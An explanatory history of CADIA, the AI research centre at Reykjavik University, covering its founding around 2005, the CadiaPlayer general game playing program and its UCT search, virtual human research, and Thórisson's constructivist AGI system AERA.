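# CADIA, the artificial intelligence research centre at Reykjavik University: its founding, people and history

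## What is CADIA, and how did it begin?

CADIA, the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents, is the artificial intelligence research centre of Reykjavik University, a private university in Iceland. Its Icelandic name, Gervigreindarsetur HR, means the university's artificial intelligence centre. The computer scientists Kristinn R. Thórisson and Yngvi Björnsson founded it around 2005 and ran it together in its early years. Its best-known work includes CadiaPlayer, a program that won world championships at playing games it had not encountered before, and Thórisson's research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn many unrelated tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee.

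An intelligent agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. A chess program acts in this sense, since each move it makes changes the position it faces next, whereas a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs only gives an answer. Björnsson (2020) described AI as a whole in similar terms in *Gervigreind/Gagnavísindi 101*, a lunchtime lecture for Ský, the Icelandic computing society. He said the field tries to give computer systems the ability to perceive and understand their environment, make decisions on their own and learn from experience, and he gave the self-driving car as an example. CADIA's work on agents has included both game-playing programs and animated characters that hold conversations.

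A research centre at Reykjavik University is a loose group of professors in the Department of Computer Science (formerly the School of Computer Science) who share a field, together with the students and postdoctoral researchers they supervise, rather than a building or an organisation with its own payroll. A sister centre, the Icelandic Centre of Excellence in Theoretical Computer Science (ICE-TCS), is the clearest example because it publishes annual reports. Its *Annual Report 2023* lists seven core permanent members at the university, one of them from the engineering department. It also lists Björnsson as a member, with CADIA as his primary affiliation, so a professor can belong to two centres at once. Grants from the Icelandic Research Fund paid for four postdoctoral researchers, and that fund or the university's own research fund supported six PhD students. This funding is not guaranteed,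 and in its 2024 round the Icelandic Research Fund rejected every application from the centre's postdocs and PhD students.

CADIA very probably works on the same footing, with no legal existence apart from the university. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a non-profit that Thórisson founded in late 2009 to link academic AI research with industry, is a separate entity. In *The Rise Of The Machines* (2016), an article in the English-language magazine Reykjavík Grapevine, Thórisson said the two differ in purpose. He said CADIA works mostly on basic research questions and has trouble committing to dates and deliverables because education comes first in a university lab.

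### A young university

Reykjavik University opened in 1998 and merged with the Technical University of Iceland in 2005. Its computer scientists were then building up research alongside their teaching. ICE-TCS dates its founding to 29 April 2005, around the same time as CADIA's. That year a group of students also started the Icelandic Society for Intelligence Research, which IIIM calls the country's first AI society. The students set up a wiki to collect information about AI, which IIIM says soon became the most complete online source on the subject in Icelandic.

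Thórisson told Reykjavík Grapevine that in the years before the financial crash of 2008, banks were snapping up computer science students who might otherwise have gone into research or start-ups. A centre of this kind relies heavily on its students, so the competition must have affected CADIA, though he gave no figures for how many it lost.

### Two founders with little in common

Thórisson joined the university in 2004. He had completed his doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 1996 with a thesis on "communicative humanoids", which presented a computational model of the skills people use in face-to-face dialogue. The thesis treats conversation as a problem of timing and coordination. A speaker watches the listener's eyes and hands while choosing words, and the listener nods or interrupts within a fraction of a second. A machine that joins a conversation has to do all of this at once. One result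 of the work was Gandalf, an animated character that answered spoken questions about the solar system and responded to where its partner looked and pointed.

He also had industry experience. According to his staff page, Thórisson co-founded Radar Networks, a San Francisco company backed by Paul Allen's Vulcan Ventures, where he helped to invent Twine, an early large site on the Semantic Web. The Semantic Web is an attempt to label online information so that computers can process its meaning. The biographical note in IIIM's *Newsletter* (2013) adds that he consulted for NASA and British Telecom and taught at Columbia University and at KTH in Stockholm. His collaboration with Honda's research institute in the United States produced a software architecture that let the humanoid robot ASIMO play board games with children. These projects share a focus on integration. On his staff page, Thórisson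 takes the view that a mind results from a great many mechanisms working together, so researchers have to build large, complete systems to learn how it works.

Björnsson's background was in game search at the University of Alberta in Canada. Game search means making a program look ahead through possible moves and replies while skipping hopeless ones. He was part of the Alberta team, led by Jonathan Schaeffer, that proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The team first worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces on the board. It then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play needed for the proof reached those positions. By the time the proof appeared, Björnsson was in Reykjavik helping to run CADIA.

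Playing checkers and holding a conversation require very different kinds of AI. A checkers program has the exact rules and the full board position, and the difficulty is the number of possible continuations. A conversational machine has no complete set of rules, works from imperfect sound and images, and has to respond quickly enough to keep the other person engaged. Both can be called "agents" because both have to choose what to do next, so a centre with that word in its name could house both lines of work without combining them into one project.

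### The founding date

CADIA's founding is usually dated to 2005. Þórisson (2018), whose name is also spelled Thórisson, lists CADIA as academic AI research from 2005 in his lecture slides *Íslenskar vitvélar* and names himself as a co-founder. IIIM's *A Bridge between Academia and Industry* gives the same year. So does the University of Iceland's *Friday Coffee at Mýrin* (2026), a notice for a talk by Thórisson and his colleague Stefán Ólafsson, which describes the centre as doing research "since 2005". This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent sources would provide, because Thórisson founded and directs IIIM, and the hosts of a talk commonly take such details from the speakers.

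Two of Thórisson's own recollections fit less well. In an essay that IIIM reprinted in 2013 from a 2011 Danish government publication, he writes that he had been running CADIA with Björnsson for four years when the financial crash threatened his plans for the new institute in late 2008. That would put the start in late 2004. But in November 2016 he told Reykjavík Grapevine that the centre was in its eleventh year, which, taken literally, would put the start between November 2005 and November 2006.

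The difference in dates probably comes from loose counting. In the same answer to the magazine, Thórisson said that "we laid the groundwork" for the lab in 2004 and 2005. Counting from the first plans, or from his arrival at the university, gives 2004, while counting from when the centre was up and running gives 2005 or a little later. 2005 is therefore a reasonable founding date, give or take about a year, but there is no good basis for naming a day or month.

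An announcement from 2005 would settle the matter, but none seems to be online, though Icelandic newspapers may have carried one. Thórisson's list of his press coverage, on Reykjavik University's staff site, goes back only to 2008. Its earliest entries include a feature on CADIA from March of that year, published in a paper that Rannís, the national research funding agency, distributed with the daily *Morgunblaðið*. The centre had been active for some time by then, and it appears earlier in the records of a European research grant.

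### The plan for a robotics centre

The grant paid for project number 17024, Platform for Cognitive Robotics (P4CR). CORDIS, the European Union's public database of the research it funds, classes the grant as a Marie Curie international re-integration grant under the Sixth Framework Programme, the Union's research programme for 2002 to 2006. Grants of this type helped researchers who had been working outside Europe to re-establish themselves there, as Thórisson was doing after his recent return from the United States.

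The project description defined cognitive robotics as the attempt to give machines mental and motor skills comparable to those of humans. The team planned to develop a software platform for building large AI systems, with tools for work on vision, hearing, speech recognition and synthesis, dialogue, and the representation of knowledge. They would use it to build a prototype "virtual robot" with a graphical face, a body and a voice. The robot would perceive people through cameras and microphones, interpret their speech and gestures, and answer in real time with speech and facial gestures of its own. It would also control computer graphics and sound, so that it could teach students and tell them stories. The project's longer-term aim was to set up a research network and "a world-class cognitive robotics research center at Reykjavik University".

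CORDIS's *Final Activity Report Summary* is almost wholly about publicity, so it is hard to judge from it how much of the virtual robot the team completed. It does show that the group was quick to publicise its work. Thórisson started and managed a full-day AI festival, which ran two years in a row, with three hours of lectures, an exhibition, and prizes for an AI competition. CADIA students also gave concerts there with professional musicians of experimental electronic music. The press list has 18 entries, from the spring of 2006 to March 2007. Six are from 22 September 2006, when *Morgunblaðið* ran an article about an artificially intelligent radio host. Another entry, an interview of 28 April 2006, concerns a "robot opera" and a robot called Skundar. The radio host sounds related to the conversational machine in the plan, although it would not need a graphical face.

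CADIA partly resembled the plan. The talking virtual robot continues directly from Thórisson's thesis, and speech and socially interactive characters became lasting subjects of research at the centre. The centre also worked on physical robots. CADIA's *Robot Interaction Laboratory* describes one member group as combining robotics, vision, speech and language, and machine learning, which is close to the plan's list of subjects, with behavioural neuroscience added.

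But the plan in the project description does not include games, although general game playing, with CadiaPlayer, became one of the centre's main successes. The centre's name also leaves out robotics. The grant most likely describes what Thórisson wanted to build, and CADIA probably became broader because Björnsson brought a second programme of research. It is less clear whether the grant helped create the centre. The description refers to a future research centre, which fits the groundwork of 2004 and 2005, but does not identify that centre as CADIA.

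### "Iceland's first AI lab"

The biographical note on Thórisson in IIIM's newsletter calls him the co-founder of "CADIA, Iceland's first AI lab". He founded IIIM and was directing it at the time. IIIM's biography of Hannes Högni Vilhjálmsson, a CADIA professor who sits on IIIM's board, refers to the centre only as the university's AI lab. Reykjavik University's news item on a new national computing centre, *ISK 1.4 billion allocated for Iceland to establish national AI and supercomputing*, describes CADIA as the country's leading AI research centre, rather than its first.

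Whether CADIA was Iceland's first AI lab depends on what counts as an AI lab. Icelandic researchers were using methods now called AI well before 2005. Jón Atli Benediktsson, an electrical engineer at the University of Iceland, published work in the 1990s on using neural networks to classify satellite images. If a research group doing that sort of work counts, CADIA was not the first. The claim is plausible if an AI lab means a standing university centre whose declared subject is artificial intelligence, and there is no obvious earlier candidate. The students who started their AI society in 2005 evidently thought there was a gap to fill, which weakly supports the narrower claim.

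Accounts by outsiders are of limited help. In October 2012, *h+ Magazine* published an article by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel on the "recent rise" of AI in Iceland. IIIM's *Rise of AI in Iceland* directed readers to it. The article centred on an interview with Thórisson and his brother Hrafn Thorri. Two months before the article appeared, Goertzel had been an invited lecturer at a summer school that Thórisson organised in Reykjavik.

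## Who has worked at CADIA, and on what?

Apart from Thórisson's work on AGI, most of CADIA's research has come from two groups. Björnsson leads the group on games and search, and Hannes Högni Vilhjálmsson leads the group on virtual humans, which are animated characters that use speech, gaze, gesture and position to interact socially. CADIA also has a smaller robotics laboratory, and researchers in language technology, conversational agents and interactive storytelling have had looser ties to the centre.

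### Playing games from the rules alone

Traditional chess programs owed much of their strength to knowledge their developers had spent years adding, such as the value of a knight or the danger of an exposed king. None of this knowledge helped the programs play other games. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game it has never seen and has to play it well almost at once, without further human help. Stanford University's Logic Group is the main organiser of an annual general game playing competition that began in 2005. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit the competition with reviving interest in general problem-solving methods, though Genesereth started it and Björnsson has won it.

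The rules are written as logical statements in Game Description Language. They define the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, the end of the game and each player's score, from 0 to 100. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines and chess may take several hundred. In competition the organisers scramble the names of pieces and squares, so a program cannot recognise chess from the word "pawn". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, the programs get 5 or 10 minutes to analyse the rules and then one minute for each move.

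The first successful programs looked a few moves ahead and rated the resulting positions by rules of thumb that seemed to suit most games. One such rule was to leave the opponent with few legal moves. Cluneplayer, the 2005 champion, relied heavily on this rule in the final game of the 2006 competition, a variant of checkers with forced moves. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, the best way the program could find to limit its opponent's moves was to give away its own pieces.

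### How CadiaPlayer chooses a move

Björnsson and his PhD student Hilmar Finnsson built CadiaPlayer without any such rules of thumb. The program simulates many complete games from the current position and plays the move with the best average result (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009, *CADIAPLAYER*). Even when the simulated moves are random, the side with the better position wins more often over many games. The program therefore needs only the final scores, with no measure of what makes a position good along the way.

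Simulating every move equally often would waste time on bad ones. But if the program dropped a move after a few poor results, it might miss a good move that had been unlucky. CadiaPlayer balances the two risks with a formula called UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees. Whenever a simulated game reaches a position stored in memory, the program picks the move with the highest value of

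Q + C·√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. The second part is a bonus for moves the program has tried less often, and the constant C sets the size of the bonus. The program tries unvisited moves first.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and C is 50. Move A has an average score of 60 from 80 visits, and its bonus is about 12, for a total of 72. Move B has an average of 50 from 20 visits, and its bonus is about 24, for a total of 74. The program tries B next. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if B keeps averaging 50, the program goes back to A after four more visits. With C at 40, the value Björnsson and Finnsson used in their tests, A would be narrowly ahead instead, by 69.6 to 69.2.

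Each simulation adds one new position to memory, so the stored tree of moves grows deepest along the most promising lines. The basic version of the program plays random moves from the edge of the tree to the end of the game. When its time is up, it ignores the bonus and plays the move with the highest average. It also keeps separate averages for each player, since in some of these games one player's gain is not another's loss.

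Björnsson and Finnsson tested the method in eight two-player games, with 250 games per match and 10 seconds per move. Against a player that ran only random simulations, the UCT version won between 77% and 93% of the time. Some of that advantage came from storing positions, which also let the program run more simulations in the same time. To isolate the effect of the UCT formula, they gave the random player a stored tree but not the formula. The full version still won between 69% and 89% of the time, so most of the benefit came from the formula.

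A weakness of random simulations showed up in Breakthrough, a game in which pieces race to the far side of a chessboard. CadiaPlayer tended to push an advanced piece onto a square where the opponent could capture it. Every other reply lost for the opponent, so the move scored well in simulations where the opponent replied at random. To address this, Finnsson and Björnsson had the program record each move's average result across all positions and favour the high-scoring moves when simulating. The improved program won 89% of its Breakthrough games against the old one. It also won 76% in TCCC, a mixture of tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Connect Four, which is better evidence that the method works more widely, since they designed it with Breakthrough in mind. The method made no measurable difference in Connect Four itself.

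The method had other limits that the remedy did not address. In some chess-like games neither side makes progress for a long time, so each simulation takes too long. Björnsson and Finnsson also call UCT "helpless" on complex single-player puzzles, where random play almost never finds a solution.

### Three championships and a start-up

CadiaPlayer won the competition on its first attempt in 2007, and again in 2008 and 2012. CADIA publishes the most complete results. UNSW, an Australian university that entered a rival program in 2008, lists the same three wins.

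The finals were short, and Björnsson and Finnsson acknowledge that luck plays a part in such knockouts. In 2008, for example, CadiaPlayer beat Cluneplayer by two games to one. The preliminary rounds are better evidence of its strength. In 2007 they covered more than 40 different games, and CadiaPlayer scored 2,723.5 points against 2,355.5 for the runner-up, Fluxplayer. Its lead in 2008 was smaller, 1,530 to 1,429. In 2009 it came first in the preliminaries but missed the last four on a tie-break. It finished third in 2010 and second in 2011. In December 2012 it won a three-team event in Sydney for games in which some information is hidden from players, as in most card games.

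After the 2012 title, CadiaPlayer played a three-game exhibition match against Chris Welty of IBM. IIIM reported that the program "won convincingly". Genesereth and Björnsson joke that it had defeated the human race, and write that Welty took home two bottles of Scotch. The match was against only one person, so it is weak evidence of how the program would have done against people who had practised the games.

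CadiaPlayer had more influence on other researchers' programs. Programs for the board game Go already used simulations this way, and two other entrants in 2007, Ary and Jigsawbot, also chose moves by simulation, though without UCT. CadiaPlayer showed that combining simulations with UCT could beat rules of thumb across dozens of unfamiliar games. By 2011, most competitors had adopted this kind of tree search, according to slides from Reykjavik University. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026), a paper from outside CADIA, credits CadiaPlayer with "a paradigm shift". The 2016 winner, WoodStock, instead chose moves by reasoning about logical constraints, according to *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025).

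Stephan Schiffel, a former rival of the group, joined CADIA as a postdoctoral researcher in 2011. He had co-written Fluxplayer, the 2006 champion, in Dresden. At CADIA, he and Björnsson compared software that works out legal moves from a game's rules. A program that processes the rules faster can run more simulations before it has to move. Rannís lists their papers in *Hermi- og brjóstvitstrjáleit í alhliða leikjaspilun og öðrum flóknum ákvörðunartökuvandamálum*, a notice about a completed grant for work on game playing and other complex decisions.

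In an interview with IIIM (2012), published that May, before the third title, Björnsson discussed a start-up that had recently grown out of the game-playing research. He thought the technology could help people without technical skills design their own casual games, but said it was too early to tell how things would develop. A year later, he and Genesereth wrote that general game playing technology was not yet widely used outside the field.

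### Explaining a program's moves

Björnsson's group has since moved from making programs play well to explaining why they play as they do. The strongest chess programs now evaluate positions with neural networks, which learn from examples and produce a score without an explanation. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied Stockfish, a free program that plays far better than any human. Their version could evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older formula written by people, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare the two on the same 100,000 positions.

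The older formula adds up scores for concepts such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. Aðalsteinn Pálsson, then Björnsson's PhD student, and Björnsson estimated how much each concept contributed to the two evaluations. King safety, as the formula defines it, contributed less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the formula's. Yet in positions where the two strongly disagreed, the network's evaluation of attacks on the king was generally more realistic. The network also detected threats such as forks, where one piece attacks two others, that the older formula could detect only by searching ahead. Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that the network had learned a better method of assessing king safety than the human-written one. That conclusion rests partly on their own reading of selected positions, and they could not say what the network's method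 was.

They also used concept probing, in which a researcher trains a simple model to predict a human concept from the activity inside the network. If the predictions are accurate, the network must carry information about that concept, but the information may have little effect on the network's output. Pálsson's dissertation, *Explaining intelligent game-playing agents*, reports that probing results correlate only moderately with how important a concept is to the output.

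In March 2026, Reykjavik University announced that Björnsson had won a new Rannís grant, which will pay for two more PhD students (*Reliability and transparency all the more critical within AI systems*, 2026). The project concerns decisions that combine a neural network with search. Methods exist for explaining a network's output on its own, but Björnsson says there are few for explaining the two together.

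### Characters with a sense of social space

Vilhjálmsson came to Reykjavik University in 2006 and has also served as CADIA's director. Like Thórisson, he has a doctorate from the MIT Media Lab. He completed his thesis in 2003 and describes it as a way to improve online collaboration by animating people's avatars according to a model of face-to-face conversation.

In related work on games, his group at CADIA, the Socially Expressive Computing Group, aims to automate characters' routine social behaviour, as games already do with walking. A player in an online world such as *World of Warcraft* can make a character wave by choosing "wave" from a menu, but cannot direct every glance and change of posture by hand.

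Much of this behaviour concerns where people stand. Proxemics is the study of how close people come to friends, acquaintances and strangers. People in conversation also tend to arrange themselves around a space they can all reach equally, often in a rough circle. Sociologists call this an F-formation. Passers-by usually walk around it, and the people in it shift to make room when someone joins. Most games use one system to plan a character's path and another to move its body, and neither accounts for these customs. A character may walk between two people who are talking because that is the shortest route.

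The group's first tool for this, CADIA Populus, represents such customs as social norms that characters react to as the situation changes. The group and IIIM developed the idea further in the Impulsion Engine, which Claudio Pedica has worked on bringing to Unity, a popular program for making games. A later project, Character Territoriality, ran from 2017 to 2019. Reykjavik University describes its aim as adding a third system, for reasoning about social space, around the two that handle paths and animation. One goal was to work out what a character should do when two social rules conflict.

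In her 2023 master's thesis, Anna Franziska Horne tested whether a character could learn some of these rules. She first drew on earlier studies of people to model how to approach a stranger politely in a public place. She then trained characters to follow the model using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The best character broke the rules significantly less often than a baseline character, partly as expected, since the training rewarded it for following them. Human participants also rated its behaviour as significantly more appropriate, which is more telling because it supports the model of politeness as well as the training. However, the comparison was with a baseline character, not with real people.

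Vilhjálmsson's group has also used virtual worlds to study people. "Cities that Sustain Us", which began in 2014, put participants in virtual versions of urban streets to learn which designs help them recover from everyday stress. The first phase was meant to test whether a virtual street has the same restorative effect as the real one, an assumption the rest of the project depends on. Later phases developed software for running such experiments and applied it to real planning projects. In 2020 Vilhjálmsson helped set up Envalys, a company that analyses how planned surroundings may affect the people who will live in them.

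Angelo Cafaro, a PhD student in the group who graduated in 2014, studied how a character's nonverbal behaviour shapes a person's first impression of it. Michelangelo Diamanti, another PhD student, who graduated in 2023, built a crowd simulation system called Agora. It represents each influence on a crowd as a heatmap of attractive and unattractive places, so researchers can combine influences by adding the maps together. He tried it out on tourists at Þingvellir national park.

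The group was still producing new work in autumn 2025, when Kjartan Már Andersen completed a master's thesis on photorealistic characters that can turn their eyes, head, chest and feet separately. A character can glance at a newcomer while its feet still point towards the others in the conversation, a sign that it does not mean to leave.

### Robots, language and stories

Torfi Thorhallsson leads CADIA's robotics group. The Robot Interaction Laboratory lists four current master's students and three projects. Its partners include fishing and technology companies, other universities, the national broadcaster RÚV and the Communication Centre for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing. The project closest to CADIA's other work is Sign and Talk, which aims to combine Icelandic speech and sign language in one system. The lab appears to be active, but its project list includes no results by which to judge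 the projects.

It is less clear which language technology work belongs to CADIA. The Robot Interaction Laboratory names a "CADIA Language and Voice Lab" among its collaborators, while AI4Europe's *Reykjavik University* lists the Language and Voice Lab and CADIA as separate units. The Language and Voice Lab's best-documented work includes Samrómur, a collection of Icelandic speech that volunteers record online. Speech recognition needs many hours of recordings, which are hard to gather for a language with so few speakers. The lab's *TTS, Language Technology, Kvistur, and Samrómur papers published* describes an effort to build the largest open collection of its kind for Icelandic, and notes that good media coverage was important for finding volunteers.

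Hrafn Loftsson, an associate professor in the department, has worked for many years on software that processes Icelandic text, including programs that label each word's part of speech and analyse sentence structure. He joined the university in 2000, before CADIA existed, and his formal connection to the centre is uncertain. Vilhjálmsson's group is more clearly linked to the field by a project, which ran from 2021 to 2023, to build an open framework for spoken dialogue in Icelandic, with automated telephone answering as one of its first uses.

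Stefán Ólafsson works at the intersection of language processing, human-computer interaction and health. He received his doctorate from Northeastern University in Boston in 2021. CRESS, Reykjavik University's centre for research on software systems, lists him among its staff. He spoke alongside Thórisson at the University of Iceland event in 2026, which suggests that he also works with CADIA.

David Thue's field is interactive storytelling, in which a program adapts the plot to what the player does. A single project, Character Territoriality, links him to CADIA. Reykjavik University names him as one of the project's managers, alongside Pedica and Vilhjálmsson. That places him in the virtual humans work between 2017 and 2019, but it does not show that CADIA had its own storytelling group.

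## How did CADIA become associated with artificial general intelligence?

CADIA's association with AGI comes mainly from Thórisson and a small group around him. In 2009 he began to argue publicly that researchers would not reach general intelligence by assembling programs by hand. His group then built a system called AERA to show an alternative. The group has presented papers at the main AGI conference in most years since. Björnsson's game-playing programs are general in a narrower sense, because they can play any game whose rules can be written in a fixed language.

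### Two decades of building by hand

After his doctoral work on conversational characters, Thórisson continued to combine separate programs into larger systems. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (Thórisson, 2009), the paper for a keynote he gave in Washington that November, describes two of them: the ASIMO software he had worked on with Honda, and an automated radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. Both consisted of modules, hand-written programs with separate jobs such as detecting an object or deciding when to speak. The modules posted their results on shared message boards for other modules to use. The largest of these systems had more than 80 modules, most of them only a few pages of code.

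Thórisson calls this approach constructionist AI because the developer works like a builder on a construction site. He and his colleagues had developed a method for it, the Constructionist Design Methodology, which let them add modules without redesigning the whole system.

He explained why he gave it up in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI (Muehlhauser, 2014, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*). He said he had wanted a system that could keep learning unrelated tasks after it left the lab, but that the method could not produce one however he redesigned it. He largely credited his collaborator Eric Nivel for his change of mind, and came to see all methods of this kind as "grossly insufficient". Nivel's software, Ikon Flux, had already run a system of hundreds of thousands of tiny components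 in live theatre performances in Paris in 2005. In March 2009, eight months before the keynote, the two presented their ideas at the second AGI conference.

### Why a general system would have to build itself

Thórisson argues that some functions of a mind, such as attention, affect all the others. A person cooking dinner has to divide attention between the pan, the recipe and a child at the door, while getting better at dividing it. Learning and analogy also affect the whole mind. Thórisson concludes that researchers cannot study such functions one at a time and combine the results later, just as nobody could understand an ecosystem by studying only one lake and three animal species.

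He then argues that hand design cannot produce connections this dense. A hand-written module is built for particular data in a particular format, so people have to write more code to make two modules work together in a new way. Modules also interact in ways their developers did not foresee, and Thórisson says these problems grow exponentially with the size of the system. After using his own method for a decade, he judged its improvement over standard practice to be "at best linear".

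Thórisson reasons that if people cannot design such a system, it has to do most of the designing itself. Developers would write a small starting program, or seed, and the system would add to and revise its own code as it gained experience. He calls this constructivist AI. He expects the system to need very small components, because a program can inspect and recombine small pieces more easily than large ones. It would also need a built-in way to track time, including how long its own reasoning takes.

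The name "constructivist AI" refers loosely to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their own knowledge. Before Thórisson used the term, *Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1989), an MIT thesis, had proposed "a constructivist approach to artificial intelligence".

Thórisson's case against hand design is stronger than his conclusion that a system must build itself. The case draws on long experience, though mostly with his own systems, as he acknowledges. The conclusion holds only if there is no other way to avoid hand design. In 2009 he also gave few specifics, and the blog Conscious Entities (2010) remarked that he offered no detailed recipe. He restated the argument at greater length in *A New Constructivist AI* (2012), and by then his group was working on AERA, which was meant to supply the recipe.

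### How AERA works

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Its fullest description is the technical report *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013). Three of the report's thirteen authors, including Nivel and Thórisson, gave CADIA as their affiliation.

The designers first write the seed, which contains a few top-level goals (called drives), basic commands such as "move hand", the kinds of thing the system can sense, and some starting models. AERA cannot directly sense whether it has satisfied a drive such as "keep operating successfully", so the designers link each drive to something it can sense, such as a reward from its owner.

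A model in AERA is a small piece of code that links a cause to an effect, and the system runs the same model in both directions. For example, a model might link moving the hand to moving the object in it. If AERA is holding a cube and moves its hand to the left, it predicts that the cube will end up on the left. If its goal is to have the cube on the left, it runs the model backwards to get two smaller goals, holding the cube and moving the hand. It keeps working backwards until it reaches a command it can carry out.

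Surprise triggers learning. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA looks through the events it recorded beforehand and creates new models that might explain what happened. These are guesses, which rest on the rule of thumb that causes come before effects. AERA then scores each model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model that has been right 2 times out of 2 scores 0.67, and one that has been right 20 times out of 20 scores 0.95. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps a new model from having much influence until it has built up a record. AERA stops using models that score too low and eventually deletes them.

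Nivel and colleagues illustrate this with buses to Reykjavik University. Suppose AERA starts with the assumption that any bus goes there. It sees two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates reach the university, while a yellow number 14 and a yellow number 15 do not. From the two successes, it forms a rule that ignores the licence plate but keeps the colour and the number. From the failures, it forms competing rules about when a yellow bus will not get there. Which rules survive depends on where later buses go.

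AERA also has to ration its computing time because it cannot follow every possible line of reasoning. It divides its reasoning into small jobs and puts them in a queue. A job moves up the queue if its deadline is close, if its result is likely to be right and if it is relevant to current goals. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of all the models behind it. A prediction from a chain of ten models, each with a reliability of 0.9, has a likelihood of only about 0.35, so long speculative chains tend to wait until there is time to spare.

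The weakest part of the design is that it infers cause from order in time. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, and a system that only observes could easily mistake the first event for the cause of the second. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA had difficulty with hidden causes. It also did not run its own experiments to test its guesses. Its "causal models" were therefore closer to regularities that had held so far than to established causes.

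### The television interview

The group tested AERA in HUMANOBS, an EU-funded project that Reykjavik University coordinated. ISTC, an Italian partner, gives the project's dates as 31 December 2008 to 29 June 2012. CORDIS lists an EU contribution of €606,410 to the university. By the end of the project, a virtual television host was to present a ten-minute programme with the social skills of an average human host. Thórisson still described the tests as under way in a keynote abstract from October 2012, and the technical report with the detailed results came out in December 2013.

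Two people talked to each other over the equivalent of a video call, and each saw the other as an animated figure at a desk with objects on it. The AERA agent, called S1, received data on their head and arm movements, the words a speech recogniser picked out, and the pitch and timing of their voices. Its seed included commands for moving its hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of what they do. S1 also had goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which it achieved whenever the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question. S1 watched until it could predict the main events in the conversation and then took over one of the two roles.

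In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres around the desk. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of the conversation. It learned that it had to grab an object before moving it and that the word "there" went with a pointing gesture.

The second experiment was an interview about recycling things such as bottles, cans and newspapers. It used a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 started with no grammar. S1 needed about 20 hours of observation, or 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues report that it then made no mistakes as interviewer or interviewee in either experiment.

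In the most interesting test, the interview had a time limit. S1 had observed the human interviewer cutting in as the limit approached. When S1 was the interviewer, the person answering deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would run over. This suggests that it had learned something about why people interrupt, as well as when they usually do it.

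The researchers judged success by looking for mistakes in the videos and by using t-pattern analysis, a statistical method that finds sequences of events that recur with similar timing. Questions followed by answers formed the most common pattern whether or not S1 took part, and the timing was similar. S1's behaviour was somewhat simpler than the humans', but the similarities are good evidence that it had picked up the rhythm of the conversation. They do not show how much S1 understood about recycling.

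The setting was very narrow. The two people were developers of the system, and S1 was later tested with one of them. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a conference paper by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, gives the length of the test videos as about 10 minutes for the first experiment and 15 for the second, while the technical report describes "tens of minutes" in each role. A clean record over such a short time with a familiar partner is weak evidence of how S1 would perform with strangers. The researchers did not report comparing S1 with any other learning program on the same task.

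The conference paper won an award in Lisbon in 2014. A Reykjavik University news item about it, *Virtual robot takes television interview*, described S1 as having no prior information on how to do the job. That was an overstatement, since the seed gave S1 goals and models of its own actions. S1 was also well short of an average television host. Nivel and colleagues wrote that it was too early to judge whether AERA would scale up.

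### Students, prizes and conferences

Helgi Páll Helgason, a co-author of the AERA report, completed his doctorate under Thórisson in 2013 with a thesis on attention in AI systems. Arash Sheikhlar followed in 2024 with a thesis on how a machine can apply causal knowledge to new situations. Recent master's students have worked on related subjects. Hjörleifur Rörbeck, for example, worked on machines that explain themselves, and Gregorio Talevi worked on meaning.

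Prizes made the group more visible. In *Selected Publications & Presentations*, Thórisson lists Kurzweil awards for papers at the 2012 and 2013 AGI conferences. Helgason was the lead author of the first, on attention. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, was the lead author of the second, which argued that a machine with limited resources has reason to be efficient and curious. Two more papers from Thórisson's group won AGI Society awards in 2024. The awards show that AGI researchers respect the work, but they are not fully independent evidence of its importance, because Thórisson co-founded the AGI Society and the field was then small.

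He also helped to organise the field by co-editing the proceedings of the 2011 AGI conference and a 2012 journal issue on programs that write their own code, and by running the 2012 summer school in Reykjavik at which Goertzel lectured. The AGI conference came to Reykjavik University in August 2025, but CADIA's part in it seems to have been modest. IceNews' *AI event* (2025) names the AGI Society as the organiser and does not list CADIA as a host or organiser. It lists Thórisson as a keynote speaker, alongside Goertzel, Joscha Bach and the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton.

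### The challenge from large neural networks

Thórisson's warning about hand-built systems has held up better than his remedy. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks, rather than collections of hand-written modules or constructivist systems. They acquire their abilities through training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers using enormous amounts of data. People write the training program, but the network learns subjects such as chemistry and French from the data. These networks can discuss almost any subject and write complex software, whereas S1 had a 100-word vocabulary for discussing recycling.

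This is a serious problem for the 2009 argument that self-construction was the only way past the limits of hand design, because training turned out to be another way. In the MIRI interview, Thórisson classed all existing approaches as constructionist, including "sub-symbolic" ones, a category that covers neural networks. But his staff page defines a constructionist system as one that learns only within situations and tasks that a programmer has specified in detail. A program that sorts photographs fits that definition, but a language model fits it poorly because it handles requests its developers never thought of.

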